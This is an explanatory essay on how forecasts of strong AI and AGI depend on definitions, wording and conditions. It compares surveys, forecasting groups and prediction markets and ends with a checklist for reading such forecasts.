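To separate the effect of a question's wording from the effect of who answers it, we need to ask similar people both versions at the same time. AI Impacts did this in its large surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

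The combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164, so the gap between the two milestones shrank from 104 years to 69.

The two milestones seem almost identical. If an accountant's job consists of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do the job. For both questions, respondents were also told to consider what was feasible rather than what employers would adopt, so slow adoption should not explain the gap.

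Grace and colleagues did not know the cause but discussed several possibilities. If the milestones are the same, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently when the same event is worded differently. "Every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" may bring to mind surgeons and plumbers, and what could go wrong if machines replaced them. Questions about particular occupations also came before the question about all of them, which could have strengthened this effect.

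Alternatively, a job could be more than its tasks. A head teacher writes timetables and talks to parents, but also notices when a problem with the timetable is causing trouble with parents. Someone who thinks of tasks as short, separate pieces of work could reasonably expect machines to master all of a head teacher's tasks long before they could run a school.

The questions also differed in that only the one about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This difference probably explains little of the gap, because respondents would have to think a major disruption very likely for it to delay the median by 69 years.

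The framing explanation seems the most convincing, because the difficulty of combining tasks could hardly account for a 69-year gap. If this explanation is right, many researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out from whatever the question makes them think of. Neither 2047 nor 2116 would then be very reliable, and a writer who quotes only one could make the same researchers look hopeful or sceptical, depending on the date quoted.

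### A top professional or an automated coder

The Forecasting Research Institute chose an unusually exact definition for its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at predicting events). According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), the definition requires an AGI to outperform a professional in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work and to cost no more than five times as much as that person. In a survey in April and May 2026, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

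Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median panelist put the chance of that at 80%. A 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption is therefore only about a 40% chance overall. This figure is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers. Still, describing 2050 as the year by which the experts considered AGI more likely than not leaves out the condition and overstates their confidence.

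The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, starts with a much narrower machine, the "automated coder". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it exists when the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030.

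An automated coder could be hopeless at law and medicine, so it need not be strong AI. It matters to these forecasters because it could speed up AI research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses "AGI" to mean a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The "superhuman AI researcher" falls between the two. It exists when a company would rather rely on AI systems alone for its research than on the best human team in the world working without AI.

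In November the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, so much acceleration by then had less than a 4% chance. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

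### The forecasts side by side

| What must exist | Who forecasts | Median | Date of forecast | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI: four tests, including SAT mathematics and an Atari game | Metaculus, about 1,800 people | September 2027 | October 2026 | Somebody tests and announces it |
| General AI: a two-hour Turing test, exams, programming and a model car | Metaculus, about 1,900 people | November 2030 | October 2026 | Somebody tests and announces it |
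| A computer that passes the Turing test | Kurzweil | 2029 (a deadline, not a median) | 2002 and 2005 | For the bet, two-hour interviews by three judges |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo; Halstead; Lifland | November 2027; January 2029; January 2030 | August 2026 | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project | During 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
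| AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project | None given here, but a 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI better than a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute's experts; superforecasters | 2050; 2047 | April–May 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100, at no more than five times human cost |
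| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 | 2023 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | The same survey | 2116 | 2023 | None of that kind |

The last two rows show how much difference wording can make, but the two definitions of an AI that outdoes professionals show that wording doesn't explain every gap between forecasts. A top-expert-dominating AI would also meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition if it were cheap enough, so the Institute's machine should generally arrive first. But the Institute's experts put it in 2050, while the AI Futures Project thinks its own, more capable machine may well arrive before 2028. Cost and the assumption about slowdowns can account for some of this difference. So can the six months between the forecasts, since the panel answered before METR published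 its estimate. Most of the rest must be disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

People also disagree when they use the same definition. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adopts the AI Futures Project's term "superhuman AI researcher" and puts the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The project's members have also changed their own forecasts for a fixed milestone. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model. A few months later, in early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August he had moved it to November 2027.

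Forecasters also disagree about benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But forecasters can expect a late date without expecting low scores. Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, differs from Lifland largely because he thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress toward it.

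Naam offers evidence for a view like Erdil's in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing. Benchmarks favor tasks with clear right answers, but many tasks in ordinary jobs lack them. If he is right, forecasts for a machine that can do whole jobs should give later dates than forecasts based on coding benchmarks.

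In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with what happened over 18 months. He found that superforecasters underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to suspect that the Institute's dates are too late. We can't infer by how much, because someone can underestimate next year's benchmark scores and still be right that the last tenth of office work will take decades to automate.

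### Does a vague target matter?

Some forecasters think arguments over definitions are mostly a distraction. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made the more careful point that a vague target matters little when it is far away and more as we approach it. We can check his claim with a simple version of the AI Futures Project's model.

The model tracks coding uplift, u, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that u is now 2 and that u − 1 doubles every five months. He thinks an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20, so the wait in months is:

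5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. But the right threshold is uncertain, and the group's full model puts it at 32 in the median case. We can use the two thresholds as two readings of a vague definition, and see how much the choice matters from different distances:

| Present uplift | Wait until 20 | Wait until 32 | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 54.5 months | 58.0 months | 6% |
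| 2 | 21.2 months | 24.8 months | 17% |
| 12 | 3.9 months | 7.5 months | 90% |

The stricter reading always makes the forecast date about three and a half months later. Someone planning four and a half years ahead can ignore the difference, but it matters to someone who has to finish a safety test before the machine arrives and has four months under one reading and seven and a half under the other.

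Metaculus forecasts also fit this pattern. In June 2026, the predicted wait for general AI was a little over three times as long as the wait for weakly general AI. By October, both dates were closer and the gap between them had shrunk, but the wait for general AI was nearly five times as long as the wait for weakly general AI.

Irving's point holds when the definitions are stages on one path and progress along it is fast. If uplift doubled every five years instead of every five months, the same change of threshold would add three and a half years. The definitions may also require different kinds of progress. A machine that can design bridges and one that can build them may arrive far apart, because building also depends on advances in robotics. In the 2023 survey, the milestone for tasks was 24 years away and the one for occupations was 93 years away, a gap too large to ignore even in a long-range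 forecast. A vague definition is therefore harmless only if its possible meanings would be reached at about the same time.

### How to read a forecast of strong AI

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, developed methods for assessing such forecasts. They start by turning a prediction into a claim that events could prove false. If someone predicts an "Omega point" in 2040, for example, the reader has to find out what would count as one. They then look for hidden assumptions. Both steps usually make a prediction less precise, because it no longer covers futures in which the assumptions fail, but what remains is more likely to be true.

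They also found that predicted dates for AI varied widely, showed no sign of converging, and did not differ visibly between experts and non-experts. So a famous name is not much of a reason to accept a date without checking what it refers to. For a forecast of strong AI, there are four things to find:

1. **The tasks.** List what the machine has to do, and check whether the list includes physical work. Writing all of a company's code is a much shorter list than doing all of its work.
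2. **The standard.** Find the pass mark, how reliably the machine has to reach it, and any limit on cost. For a Turing test, find out how long it lasts.
3. **The comparison group.** Find out whether the machine has to match a typical college-educated adult, a professional in the top 10% or the best expert alive.
4. **The condition.** Look for phrases such as "if it arrives before 2100" or "assuming no slowdown", and for any requirement that somebody demonstrate the machine in public.

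Forecasters also give different kinds of date. Some give a mode, the single most likely year, which can be much earlier than the median. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* notes that several newspapers compared the AI Futures Project's old modes with its new medians, which exaggerated the project's change of view. Others give an expected date, which is an average, so a small chance of a very late arrival can pull it well past the median. Manifold's market on the first general AI, for example, once showed an expected date in 2036.

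The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Benaich checks his own record better than most forecasters. Lee reports that Benaich graded ten predictions from the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and that he counts every condition in a prediction, not just the easiest. But he doesn't define "AGI 2027", so there are no tasks, standard or comparison group to grade it against. Jensen Huang, who announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, could already mark it correct, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would need to see a machine that outperforms top professionals at nearly all office work.
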